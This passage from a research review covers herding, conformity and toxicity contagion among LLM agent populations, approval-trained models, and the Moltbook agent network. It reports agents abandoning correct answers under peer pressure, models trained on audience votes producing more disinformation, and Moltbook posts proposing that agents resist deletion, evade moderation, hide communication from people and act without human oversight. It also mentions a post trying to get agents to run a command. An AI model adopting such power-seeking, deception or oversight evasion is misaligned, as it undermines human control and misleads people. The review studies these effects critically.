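More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. For Gemma, the gender question was inside the boundary and the energy question was outside it. To check the boundary, the researchers took 20 random pairs for each model and started populations with about 95% of agents on the side the model disfavours. Populations inside the boundary mostly stayed on that side, and those outside it returned to the side the model favours.

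These percentages count the questions on which a population could stay stuck, but populations that started evenly split normally went where the model leaned. De Marzo and colleagues switched reasoning off in Gemini and Qwen3 and set it to the minimum in GPT-5 mini. The percentages may be lower for agents that reason first, since reasoning models herded less than the others in the song experiment.

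The S-shaped response held across three temperatures and five wordings of the prompt. But the wording shifted β and *h* enough to move some questions across the boundary, so an exact list of vulnerable questions would apply to only one wording of the prompt.

Larger populations looked at least as vulnerable as smaller ones. As populations grew from 20 to 500 agents, the majority's pull stayed level or rose slightly, while the model's leaning weakened. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) described an earlier experiment that used neutral options and the same formula without *h*. For most models in that experiment, the pull instead weakened as groups grew, until agents could no longer agree in any practical amount of time. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The change of models or the political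 content of the newer questions might explain the difference.

### Stubborn agents and lasting change

A population needs a push to settle on the disfavoured side. De Marzo and colleagues provided one by adding stubborn agents, which never change their position, and later removing them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents alongside 50 regular ones moved the population of Gemma agents to classification by biological sex, and it stayed there after they left. On the energy question, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

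They then gradually varied the number of stubborn agents, from 30 for one side to 30 for the other and back again. With the same number present, the regular agents could be on either side, depending on which side the stubborn agents had favoured before. No agent remembers anything, but each responds to the others' current positions, which reflect earlier ones, so the population has a kind of memory. Physicists call this hysteresis and also see it in magnets, which the same equation describes.

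The formula also gives the number of stubborn agents needed to switch a population from one side to the other, since regular agents respond to the balance of the whole list. For β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, it takes about 15 stubborn agents to turn 50 regular agents away from their preferred side. Once those 15 have left, about six stubborn agents for the preferred side are enough to move the population back, so the return takes fewer agents than the original shift.

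The tipping points the researchers measured matched such predictions closely on average. They report that on some questions, less than 10% stubborn agents was enough to tip the population. But in their main example, the 35 stubborn agents made up 41% of all agents on the list.

Other experiments found less complete or less lasting takeovers. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10% of agents stubborn shifted the population's average opinion by at most 0.15. The stubborn agents mainly prevented agreement, and with one small model the consensus rate fell from 90.7% to 16.7%. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) found that average behaviour moved back towards its earlier level once stubborn agents were gone, as expected with a single stable state. Populations outside the boundary behave the same way, so this result does not contradict the theory,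 but it shows that lasting capture is not the general rule.

A committed group can also affect which convention wins before it is large enough to take over by itself. *Indirect tipping* (2026) measured how large a group must be to overturn an established convention in populations of up to 10,000 agents. For one pair of conventions among agents running on Microsoft's Phi, each increase in the group's size widened the range of starting positions from which its convention won.

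### What "misaligned" means in these experiments

De Marzo and colleagues call a population collectively misaligned when it settles on the position opposite to the one it reaches from an even start. That outcome need not be harmful. Many people hold each view on the gender question, and the 100 pairs also include pizza versus pasta. If a model leaned towards a harmful position, a population stuck on the opposite position would be an improvement.

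The label also means least for the most vulnerable populations, those whose model has a leaning close to zero. They can get stuck on either side, but the model hardly prefers one to the other. The paper argues that a tipped population would deviate from human values, but the agents only named a side. They did not deceive anyone, help with a harmful request or write a post. The experiment shows that a majority can override a preference. Testing whether it can also override safety training would require questions where one answer is clearly unsafe.

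Like the earlier models of herding, the formula treats the two sides alike, so by itself it does not favour extreme positions.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, say that they do not use "collective misalignment" to mean misalignment with human values. In their game, two agents at a time each choose one of two words and earn points if the words match, and each agent remembers its last five meetings. The researchers compared a model's first choice, before it has any memories, with the word its population settled on.

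Interaction sometimes strengthened the initial preference, sometimes created one where there had been none, and sometimes reversed it. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". This happened without outside pressure, because the model's preference changed once its prompt contained past meetings. Testing one agent alone can therefore mislead researchers about which word a group will choose, even from a neutral start. Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. However, the agents earned points for matching, so this was a test of coordination, and agents on a forum may have no such incentive.

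### What makes a single model conform

Opinion questions have no correct answer, so agreeing with the majority is not necessarily a mistake. Other experiments ask a model questions it can answer correctly on its own, but show it wrong answers from others. They follow the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing a group give an obviously wrong answer.

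Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, gave 12 open models simple visual tasks, such as matching a colour, using only images that each model always judged correctly when alone. Most models gave the wrong answer more often with each added wrong peer, up to ten, and some did so almost every time. A few levelled off after three or four peers, as people do. Harder images raised conformity, but the model's confidence in the right answer had no consistent effect. Most models also conformed more when the prompt said that others would see their answer.

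Conformity depended heavily on whether the peers were unanimous. In one model that the researchers examined closely, it fell markedly when as few as a fifth of the peers were right, and it almost disappeared when half were.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports similar effects of the number of peers and the difficulty of the question in 23 open models. The table shows how often the models switched from a correct answer to the one their peers named.

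| Questions | One wrong peer | Four wrong peers |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| Hard science, multiple choice | 36.5% | 54.8% |
| Factual recall without options | 42.5% | 71.0% |

Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model gives up easily. But even among answers that models had kept when one peer was wrong, four peers overturned 14.7% on general knowledge and 34.4% on hard science. Models that knew more conformed less on the multiple-choice questions, but size made no difference between 14 and 70 billion parameters.

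Ten unanimous peers give an agent more apparent evidence than two do, but a larger population with the same split of opinion does not necessarily do so. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found no trend in conformity across populations of 10 to 40 agents when four-fifths of the agents privately disagreed with a policy. Conformity stayed between 55% and 65%, although the agents had instructions to fit in, which may have mattered more than population size.

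A model's conformity can also depend on who its peers are. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers. Without group labels, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.7% when labels placed the peers in the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they placed them in another group. Peers from the model's own family, such as other Llama models, raised the rate to 16.4%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Peers from a different family lowered it to 6.9%.

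On a network where agents can tell which model the others run on, mixing models might therefore slow a cascade. It would help less if the models shared the same leanings, and De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models had similar ones. Soffer and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning cut conformity to unlabelled peers by half, to 6.7%, and removed most of the group effects.

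### Resisting wrong peers and learning from right ones

Hussain and Nielbo measured both resistance and receptivity, because an agent that never changes its mind cannot be misled but also cannot learn from others. Resistance is how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers are unanimously wrong. Receptivity is how often it replaces a wrong answer when its peers unanimously give the right one.

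Five prompts meant to reduce conformity all made models more resistant to wrong peers but less receptive to right ones. The strongest published method, which asks the model to reflect on its answer, raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points on general knowledge and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Another prompt, written specifically to avoid this trade-off, told the model to decide on the merits, but it also raised resistance and lowered receptivity. Right and wrong peers look alike in the conversation, so an instruction to trust peers less applies to both.

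Reasoning helped on subjects such as mathematics, where the model could work out an answer and so had evidence of its own. There it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On subjects that depend on recall, it changed neither significantly. Most forum disputes are closer to the second kind, since an agent cannot calculate whether a political claim or a rumour about another agent is true. Access to a reliable source might help in these disputes, but Hussain and Nielbo did not test this.

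Researchers disagree about whether peers do more harm than good. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared the effects of unanimous peers and a divided group on four small models. When peers were unanimously wrong, models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, up from 15.6% with the divided group. When peers were unanimously right, models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, a smaller increase from 32.7%. In Hussain and Nielbo's larger models, right peers corrected 59.6% of wrong answers on general knowledge, while wrong peers overturned 22.8% of correct ones. The studies used different baselines as well as different models. In Qu and colleagues' divided group, the right answer already had three of six votes, which left less room for improvement.

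Training agents to work together does not necessarily make them less prone to conformity. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, used reinforcement learning to train models on quizzes with peers of varying reliability. The method that gave the best overall performance also made the models more susceptible to social influence.

### What a ranked feed would change

The agents in De Marzo's experiments saw every other agent's position once, in random order, so their lists represented the population accurately. The top of a vote-ranked feed may not be representative. De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the balance they observe, so a minority that posts more, or that an algorithm promotes, could pass the tipping point with fewer agents than it would otherwise need.

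The formula shows roughly how large this effect is. If 60% of agents support A but nine of the ten posts at the top of the feed do, an agent with β = 2 and a leaning of 0.1 towards B would choose A 60% of the time after reading the full list, and 94% of the time after reading only the top ten. The change in what the agent sees has the same effect as a much stronger pull. Hashemi and colleagues likewise found that sorting songs by popularity made most models herd more than visible counts alone did.

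Ranking could also hide dissent. In the colour task, a few correct answers weakened conformity, but a feed that drops the posts with the fewest votes may leave out the ones that break unanimity. Posts also contain arguments, whereas the agents here saw only labels. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests on general knowledge, adding a one-line reason to the wrong answer raised conformity slightly, from 22.8% to 24.9%, while stating the answer with great certainty lowered conformity to 18.6%. A confident tone alone may therefore do little to make agents agree with an extreme post, though it could still attract attention or votes.

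## Whether agents favour and imitate extreme posts

Herding alone favours neither extreme nor mild posts, so any drift towards extremes depends on what agents prefer and imitate. Models favour posts about politics and social problems, but their preference for toxic posts depends on the instructions in the prompt. A hostile message also makes later messages more hostile, although the effect can fade within a few replies once the hostile text is no longer in the prompt.

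### Retelling a story

Psychologists use transmission chains to find out what kinds of information people prefer to pass on. One person retells a story, the next retells that version, and the researchers record which details survive. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, ran such chains with ChatGPT-3. They asked the model to shorten a story three times, each time starting from its previous version. The material came from five earlier experiments with people, and each experiment had five chains.

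The model kept the same kinds of detail that people do. It kept negative details more often than positive ones, by about 12 percentage points, and social details, such as an affair, more often than non-social ones, such as the weather, by about 32 points. The largest gap, about 52 points, was in a report on a running shoe, where the model kept threats, such as a strap that could cause a sprained ankle, and dropped ordinary complaints and neutral facts. It also tended to turn ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, into negative ones.

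*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) raises the possibility that biases too small to notice in one output grow over repeated passes. But in Acerbi and Stubbersfield's chains, most of the change happened in the first retelling, so a single summary was enough to produce the bias.

A model can keep a detail in a summary without approving of it, and someone who plans to buy the shoe may need to know about a threat. The results also come from one prompt and a model from January 2023. They are most relevant to agents that condense what they read into notes, because these agents may retain more of the alarming parts of a feed than of the rest.

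### Choosing posts without seeing votes

In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) gave models a task closer to voting. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each received 100 real posts from Twitter/X, Bluesky or Reddit and picked ten. The models saw only the text, cut to 200 characters, without likes or authors' names. In one prompt, the researchers simply told the model to rank the posts. In five others, they asked for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, draw engagement, inform people or start a debate. They ran each combination of model, platform and prompt 100 times.

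The toxicity of the chosen posts depended heavily on the prompt. The table shows how far their average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from that of the whole pool.

| Model | Prompt asks for engaging posts | Prompt asks for informative posts | Average of all six prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.138 | −0.103 | −0.014 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.120 | −0.101 | +0.017 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.028 | −0.055 | +0.002 |

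The pool's average was about 0.13, so Claude's choices were roughly twice as toxic as the pool under the first prompt and hardly toxic at all under the second. But a model choosing engaging posts is predicting what will draw likes, shares and comments, so its choices may reflect its assumptions about people more than its own preferences. Forum agents, by contrast, often have instructions to upvote what interests them. The closest prompt here asked for posts that would interest a general audience, and the models responded by choosing posts slightly more positive in tone than the pool.

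All three models favoured posts with high polarisation scores under nearly every prompt. When the prompt only told them to rank posts, the ones they chose scored 0.21 higher than the pool on a scale from 0 to 1. The score may reflect a post's topic more than its divisiveness, so this result may not show a built-in preference for divisive content. The score came from the same model that sorted the posts by topic, and the average score on each platform nearly equals the share of posts about news and social concerns: 0.45 and 45% on Twitter, 0.80 and 78% on Bluesky, and 0.82 and 82% on Reddit. A calm post about a budget vote might therefore score as high as a furious one.

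A follow-up, *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), used 10,000 tweets by 1,000 people who had stated their politics in a survey. It found the same preference for posts about public affairs. When the models were given only the text of the posts and told only to rank them, the share of posts about news and social concerns was 27.6 percentage points higher among those they chose than among those they didn't. The models also favoured longer, more negative and more opinionated posts.

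On average, centrists' share of the posts the models chose was 4.9 percentage points lower than their share of the rest, while left-leaning authors' share was 3.8 points higher and right-leaning authors' 2.6 points higher. When the researchers adjusted for topic, tone and other features of the text, left-leaning authors still had an advantage in all three models and centrists a disadvantage in two, but right-leaning authors' advantage was no longer significant. The labels describe authors rather than individual tweets, so a mild tweet by a committed partisan still counts as left- or right-leaning.

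Pagan and colleagues also tested what happened when the prompt showed each tweet's likes and retweets. The average number of likes on the chosen tweets rose from 2.8 to 7.8, so the models favoured popular tweets. Toxicity and tone became slightly weaker predictors of what they chose, which suggests that the counts weakened the models' preference for negative posts instead of reinforcing it. But these likes came from people. On a network of agents, the counts would come from earlier choices by similar models, so they would already reflect any preference those models share.

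Agents that act as users may also choose differently from models that act as editors. In *MOSAIC* (2025), a simulated social network, 92% of agents' reasons for liking or sharing a post were positive in tone, and they often mentioned community and support. Agents expressed disapproval by flagging posts, and 71% of their reasons for flagging were negative. However, a post can differ in tone from the reason for sharing it, since an agent can share a frightening warning to support its community.

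### Hostile posts and hostile replies

In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026) examined whether 30 agents with varied demographic and personality profiles imitated toxic posts. The agents ran on a model without the usual safeguards against offensive language and could not like posts. A program chose which post each agent answered, favouring recent ones, so hostile agents could not seek out hostile posts.

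More toxic posts tended to get more toxic replies, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between the toxicity of a post and that of its reply. The topic may explain part of this, because a thread about abortion may bring out harsher language in both posts and replies than a thread about a less contentious subject. The prompt may also explain part of it, because it told agents to adjust their use of toxic language to the information they received, which included the post they were answering.

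In a second test, the researchers put the five most toxic agents together with the least toxic one. These agents, including the least toxic one, became more toxic than they had been in the full population. This is better evidence of contagion because the agents kept the same profiles but interacted with a different group. However, the researchers ran the test only once, and for five times as many rounds.

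Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, isolated the effect of one hostile participant. They used GPT-4o mini to simulate 200 pairs of Reddit-style conversations. Both conversations in a pair began with the same human post, but the first agent to reply had instructions to be hostile in one and constructive in the other. The later agents all had the same neutral instructions. The researchers scored only the later agents' messages, so the first agent's insults could not inflate the result.

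| What later agents could read | Rise in average toxicity caused by the hostile responder | Toxicity of the final message |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 0.268 | 0.143 |
| Only the message they were answering | 0.166 | 0.017 |
| That message and a running summary | 0.168 | 0.147 |

Hostility spread in all three cases. It lasted when agents could read the whole conversation or a summary of it, but it had almost disappeared by the final message when they read only the message they were answering.

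Every summary scored below 0.5, a common threshold for calling a text toxic, because the summariser removed the insults but kept the conflict, for example by noting that the discussion had become heated. It is unclear how much the summary alone raises toxicity. When agents saw it without the message they were answering, toxicity rose by 0.012 on one of the paper's measures and 0.097 on another. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the effect through clean-looking summaries was 0.015 (standard error 0.008), so it may be close to zero for that model.

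Redacting toxic messages before the program stored or summarised them cut the average rise from 0.168 to 0.003. Cleaning up the finished summary instead reduced the average rise but left some of the hidden influence in place. An agent that keeps notes on its feed could therefore carry hostility from one visit to the next even if a filter checks the notes.

Toxicity can spread among agents without escalating. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, ran 30 simulations of a month on the technology forum of Voat, a Reddit-like site. The feed ranked posts by number of reactions, counting dislikes as well as likes, and the agents again ran on an uncensored model. Replies were more toxic than opening posts, but apart from that difference, toxicity did not grow as threads got deeper.

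Hostile posts can draw hostile replies without toxicity growing along a thread. Suppose each reply is 40% as far above normal toxicity as the message before it. The excess falls to 16% of its original size after two replies and about 6% after three. Toxicity would grow along the thread only if agents amplified the hostility they read, or if the hostile message kept reappearing in their prompts, which could happen if a feed kept it at the top for hours.

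The simulated forum's opening posts were nearly four times as toxic as real ones on Voat (0.116 compared with 0.031), while its comments were less toxic than real comments. The agents' personas caused much of this toxicity, since neutral personas cut average toxicity by 47% in a shorter test. Tomašević and colleagues did not run the forum with an unranked feed, so we cannot tell from their results whether the ranking contributed.

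Changing the prompt may also make agents less likely to share harmful posts. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), which examines agents on the social network Chirper, added a step that asks the model to consider a post's harmful effects. Agents then said they were less willing to share their harmful posts again. The test recorded only these stated intentions, which may not match what the agents go on to post.

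### Agents that exaggerate a user's history

Many agents also receive a record of earlier posts under their own name, which shows them how they are supposed to sound. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) tested how faithfully models follow such a record. They built agents to imitate 1,186 people who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election on X, and had each agent reply to tweets that the person it imitated had answered. Some agents received only a score for the person's political leaning, while others received the person's username, profile text and 30 past tweets.

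The tweet history made the agents more partisan. When DeepSeek imitated Republicans, the share of its replies that took the Republican side rose from about 45% when it was given the score to 95% when given the history. When it imitated people whose tweets were mostly neutral, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. So the agents took sides even when imitating people who usually didn't.

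They also overused outward signs of partisanship. Fewer than 4% of the real replies contained a hashtag and about 13% contained an emoji, while Mistral used each in more than 49% of its replies. Hashtags such as #MAGA appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in real ones.

Toxicity followed a similar pattern but varied more between models. Agents wrote few toxic replies when given only the score. When given the history, most models tended to write replies that were more toxic than the typical tweet in the prompt, and Google's models wrote toxic replies more often than real people, whose replies were toxic roughly 5% of the time. Nudo and colleagues suggest that models give too much weight to the most striking features of the examples.

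If an agent exaggerates its history and its new post then joins that history, each post could be a little more extreme than the last. Votes might speed this up if the program shows the agent its most successful posts. Nudo and colleagues tested only single replies based on human tweets, so they did not show that the exaggeration compounds. The prompt also told agents to use the tweets as a guide to personality and tone, and an agent without a person to imitate may have less to exaggerate.

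### A feed of popular posts compared with no feed

In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) let agents vote on what the next agents would read and compared the outcome with a population that had no such feed. None of the contagion tests above did both. The study ran 448 trials with seven open models: four small ones from different families and three larger versions.

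Each trial had 12 agents with different personas and lasted six rounds. The agents debated one of four questions about platform policy, such as whether feeds should be chronological by default. Half started in favour and half against, and each side had equal numbers of strong, moderate and weak supporters of its position. In every round, each agent wrote a post of at most 180 characters, updated its stance and voted on up to five posts by others. In the ranked-feed condition, agents then read five posts from the previous round, ordered by likes. In the control condition, they saw only the question.

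The feed made the agents' final posts slightly more alike in wording. The score for shared vocabulary gives more weight to rarer words and runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical wording). The feed raised this score by 0.008 in the small models (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.012) and by 0.011 in the larger ones (0.007 to 0.015). The increase appeared on all four questions and in six of the seven models. It does not mean that the agents came to agree, because they can use the same words to argue opposite sides.

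To see whether the feed also suppressed views, the researchers designated one side in each trial and measured the share of its initial supporters who still supported it at the end. In the small models, the feed lowered this share by 3.9 percentage points. With six initial supporters in each of 64 trials, that is a net loss of about 15 out of 384 agents, about 12 of them running on Qwen 3.5 4B. In the larger models, the loss was about 3 out of 288, which could easily be chance. The test is also weak evidence about what happens to small minorities, because both sides began with half the agents.

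Two further conditions tested coordinated campaigns, using either one hostile account or four to argue for the same side of the question. In both conditions, every ordinary agent read one hostile post and four ordinary ones in each round after the first, which made 60 hostile views per trial. On a stance scale from −3 to 3, four accounts moved the small models 0.057 further than one did (−0.009 to 0.125), but moved the larger models 0.040 less (−0.113 to 0.035). Neither difference was significant.

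Four accounts did not reliably persuade agents better than one when both had the same reach. The experiment fixed reach in advance, which removed one of the main advantages four accounts might have on a real vote-ranked feed, where they could upvote each other's posts.

Comparing the ranked feed with the control cannot isolate the effect of the votes, because agents in the control read no posts. Any difference could come from reading other agents' posts, regardless of their order. A third group that reads five randomly chosen posts would help separate the two effects. If vocabulary converged just as much in that group, ranking by votes would have added nothing to the convergence.

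A ranked feed also shows nearly every agent the same five posts, and reading the same posts could make agents sound alike whether or not those posts are popular. Researchers would therefore need some trials in which all agents read the same random posts and others in which each agent reads a different selection.

Usman and Williamson did not report whether the feed made posts more toxic or stances more extreme, so the agents may have converged on mild wording. Their released data include each agent's stance in every round, so others could check whether the feed pushed agents towards the ends of the scale.

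### Training on audience approval

People who earn likes for outrage tend to express more of it, and models can learn similarly when developers train them on what audiences liked. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, in this way. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

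For each item, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini, playing 20 different characters, compared them, and the researchers trained the model to produce the version that most characters preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments on both versions. The table shows this second method's results on new items. The winning percentages compare the trained model with the same model before training, so 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o labelled the harmful behaviour, and human raters checked the accuracy of its labels.

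| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: contests won | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Sales: pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: contests won | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Elections: populist statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media: contests won | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
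| Social media: posts that encourage harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Approval rose in every task and harmful behaviour rose on nine of the ten measures, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen, so together they don't show the size of the trade-off in either model.

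The relative increases can also sound larger than they are. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, or about 32 extra posts among 1,024. Only about three or four more posts encouraged harmful behaviour. The changes ranged from inflammatory to minor. One trained model wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", while another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

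Llama's social media posts became more popular and less false, so winning approval does not always require deception. The experiment also had no comparison model trained on randomly picked versions. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with the simpler training method (from 0.9% to 1.4%) but won almost no additional contests, which suggests that training a model on its own writing may cause some of the errors regardless of what the audience prefers.

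A language model played the audience, so the results are better evidence of what agents approve of than of what people approve of. El and Zou checked the results with human judges only for Llama's sales pitches, where people chose the trained model's version in 56% of 925 comparisons. The simulated audience compared the two messages without seeing the source material, so it could not penalise invented details. Agents that vote on a post without opening the article behind it cannot penalise them either.

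This training changes the model itself, which reading a feed does not, so the new habits would appear in every copy of the model and on every platform. Forum votes have that effect only if someone collects them and trains a model on the highest-voted posts.

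## What rose to the top on networks of deployed agents

On Moltbook, agents belonging to thousands of different people post and vote in public, whereas in laboratory studies researchers choose the agents, the posts and often the votes. In the site's first days, the posts with the most upvotes were declarations of rule over other agents and advertisements for cryptocurrencies. This is weak evidence of a drift towards extreme content, because the vote counts were unreliable and people probably prompted many of the posts that became famous. There is also little sign that agents went on to write more of what had earned them votes.

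### How agents read and vote on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is divided into topic forums called submolts. People are supposed to read it without taking part. An owner connects an OpenClaw agent by installing a file of instructions. *Form Without Function* reports that the agent then fetches a second file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and works through it as a checklist.

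Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, a report by security researchers, lists three sets of posts that agents requested on these visits: the 15 newest from the forums and accounts they followed, the 15 newest on the whole site, and the top ten in the "hot" ranking. Votes affected only the "hot" ranking. New agents automatically followed the largest forums, so the two sets of newest posts were nearly identical.

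The wording of the checklist strongly affected how agents voted. *Form Without Function* compared archived versions of the instruction files with what agents did. Agents mostly ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. Commenting was part of the routine before voting was. Some early posts may therefore have few votes only because agents had no explicit instruction to vote.

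Owners also write files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules. But these files do not have to specify which posts the agent should like, according to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026). An agent's votes may therefore reflect its underlying model as much as its owner's wishes.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) followed Moltbook until 6 October 2026. Its dataset contains 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 agents, 12% of the 1.5 million that the site reported as registered. The number of agents active each week peaked at about 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than 90%. By October, agents were still writing about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents were joining daily.

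Most research on Moltbook covers its first few weeks, when the site was at its busiest and most chaotic. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* found that many accounts from that period posted briefly and never returned.

### Concentrated votes and almost no downvotes

*Form Without Function* covers 1.3 million posts up to 9 March. They received 3.2 million upvotes in total, but more than half received none. The Gini coefficient of upvotes was about 0.78 across posts and higher across agents (the paper gives both 0.90 and 0.93). The top 1% of agents received 43.5% of all upvotes.

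Such concentration can arise without any preference for the winning posts, as in the urn model. In June 2026, thousands of agents began using a small public wiki to help each other pass a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and kept no memory. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reproduced the very uneven distribution of agents across pages with a simple model in which agents copy what they can see.

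Agents almost never downvoted. In the March data, downvotes amounted to 0.6% of upvotes, and De Marzo and colleagues found that they were 0.31% of 13.5 million votes by October. On Reddit, they typically make up 10% to 20% of votes. Because a Reddit-style formula had almost no downvotes to subtract, a post that angered half its readers could rank as high as one that left half of them indifferent.

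Comments and upvotes also tended to go to different accounts. Accounts with negative karma, which *Form Without Function* describes as provocative, averaged 63 comments per post. The most extreme case was a post with two upvotes and, by the site's own count, 99,463 comments. That post would have been at the top of a feed ranked by comments but far down one ranked by votes.

*Form Without Function* concludes that a post's content barely affects its votes, because upvotes were almost unrelated to a post's length (a correlation of 0.06) or to whether it contained a link (0.02). These features are weak indicators of whether a post is sensational or hostile, so the finding doesn't show whether extreme posts had an advantage.

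### Power, money and toxicity in the first days

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, studied 44,411 posts from before 1 February. GPT-5.2 sorted them by topic and by five levels of risk. Its labels matched human ones for about 92% of a sample of 381 posts. Overall, it labelled 73% of posts safe, 8.4% edgy, 10.4% toxic, 6.7% manipulative and 1.4% malicious. The risk varied widely by topic:

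| Topic | Share of all posts | Safe | Toxic | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialising | 32.4% | 71.8% | 10.2% | 11.6% |
| Abstract viewpoints | 20.3% | 50.2% | 30.3% | 16.6% |
| Politics | 1.4% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 5.8% |

Technology, by contrast, was 93% safe.

One account may have written much of the risky content, which would make that content weak evidence of what the population tends to write. An agent called Hackerclaw wrote 4,535 nearly identical posts with slogans such as "No more humans", about a tenth of the site's posts. If GPT-5.2 labelled them all toxic or manipulative, Hackerclaw wrote about 60% of the posts in those two classes.

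The most upvoted posts were mainly about power and money. "A Message from Shellraiser" led with 316,857 upvotes. Three others in the top ten announced the reign of an agent called KingMolt, and several promoted cryptocurrencies. Exceptions included a philosophical post about advanced AI and a moral critique titled "The good Samaritan was not popular".

Seven of the ten most upvoted posts were also among the ten most downvoted, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the most visible posts were the most polarising. The ratio of downvotes to upvotes suggests otherwise:

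| Post (title shortened) | Upvotes | Downvotes | Downvotes per 1,000 upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Message from Shellraiser | 316,857 | 1,294 | 4.1 |
| We Did Not Come Here to Obey | 104,895 | 370 | 3.5 |
| The Iran-Crypto Pipeline | 103,119 | 133 | 1.3 |
| $SHIPYARD is live | 101,160 | 713 | 7.0 |
| The One True Currency | 88,430 | 700 | 7.9 |
| The good Samaritan | 60,381 | 394 | 6.5 |
| I Am KingMolt | 53,267 | 314 | 5.9 |

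The average in the March data was about six downvotes per 1,000 upvotes, so these posts were no more divisive than others. They drew more upvotes and more downvotes, probably because more agents saw them.

The other three posts on the downvoted list show more clearly what agents rejected. In one, the author admitted tricking agents into upvoting it. Another was an attempt to get agents to run a command, and in the third the author claimed to be a human who had hacked into the site. Jiang and colleagues infer that agents are averse to unsafe requests, but that conclusion rests on very few posts, and the one about running a command drew only 100 downvotes.

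### The accounts with 64% of the upvotes

The most striking claim about extreme content on Moltbook comes from *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook* by PropensityLabs, a group that tests AI systems for tendencies that could lead to a loss of human control. The group used Google's Gemini to look for power-seeking in the 1,000 most upvoted posts in an early Moltbook dataset. A post counted only if it described or proposed a way to gain influence on the site, such as resisting deletion, avoiding moderation, acquiring moderator rights or hiding communication from people. Abstract discussion did not count.

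Gemini flagged 93 posts by 65 accounts. It labelled 55 of the posts "governance capture", meaning that they proposed rules or hierarchies that would give agents more authority. One account, Senator_Tommy, wrote 23% of the flagged posts, many of which recruited for a "Coalition" that would act without human oversight. PropensityLabs does not report that people checked these labels, and an agent posting as a king or a senator may be playing a role rather than pursuing power.

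The 65 accounts made up 0.52% of all authors but had received 64.3% of all upvotes. This comparison is misleading because Gemini read only the most popular posts, so it could flag only popular authors. Even 93 posts picked at random from the 1,000 would on average have received 9.3% of the group's upvotes, and their authors would have received more through their other posts.

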